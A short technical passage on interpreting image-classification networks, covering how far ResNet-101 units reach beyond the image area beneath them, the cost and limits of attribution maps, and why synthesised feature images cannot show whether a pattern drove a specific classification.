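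In a ResNet-101, some positions depended on large parts of the image, well beyond the area beneath them. Enlarging a hidden activation map and laying it over the photograph can therefore highlight the wrong place. Covering the whole 7 by 7 grid takes 24,500 steps, and the resulting maps describe all channels at a position together. They also show which pixel changes would most easily silence the units, and those pixels may not be the ones that originally activated them.

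A synthesised image doesn't depend on a particular photograph, but making one takes many forward and backward passes for each unit, and the result can be hard to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues note that the image also can't show whether the network used the pattern in a specific classification. To find out, an analyst has to cover the part of the classified photograph that resembles the pattern and measure both the unit's activity and the class score.
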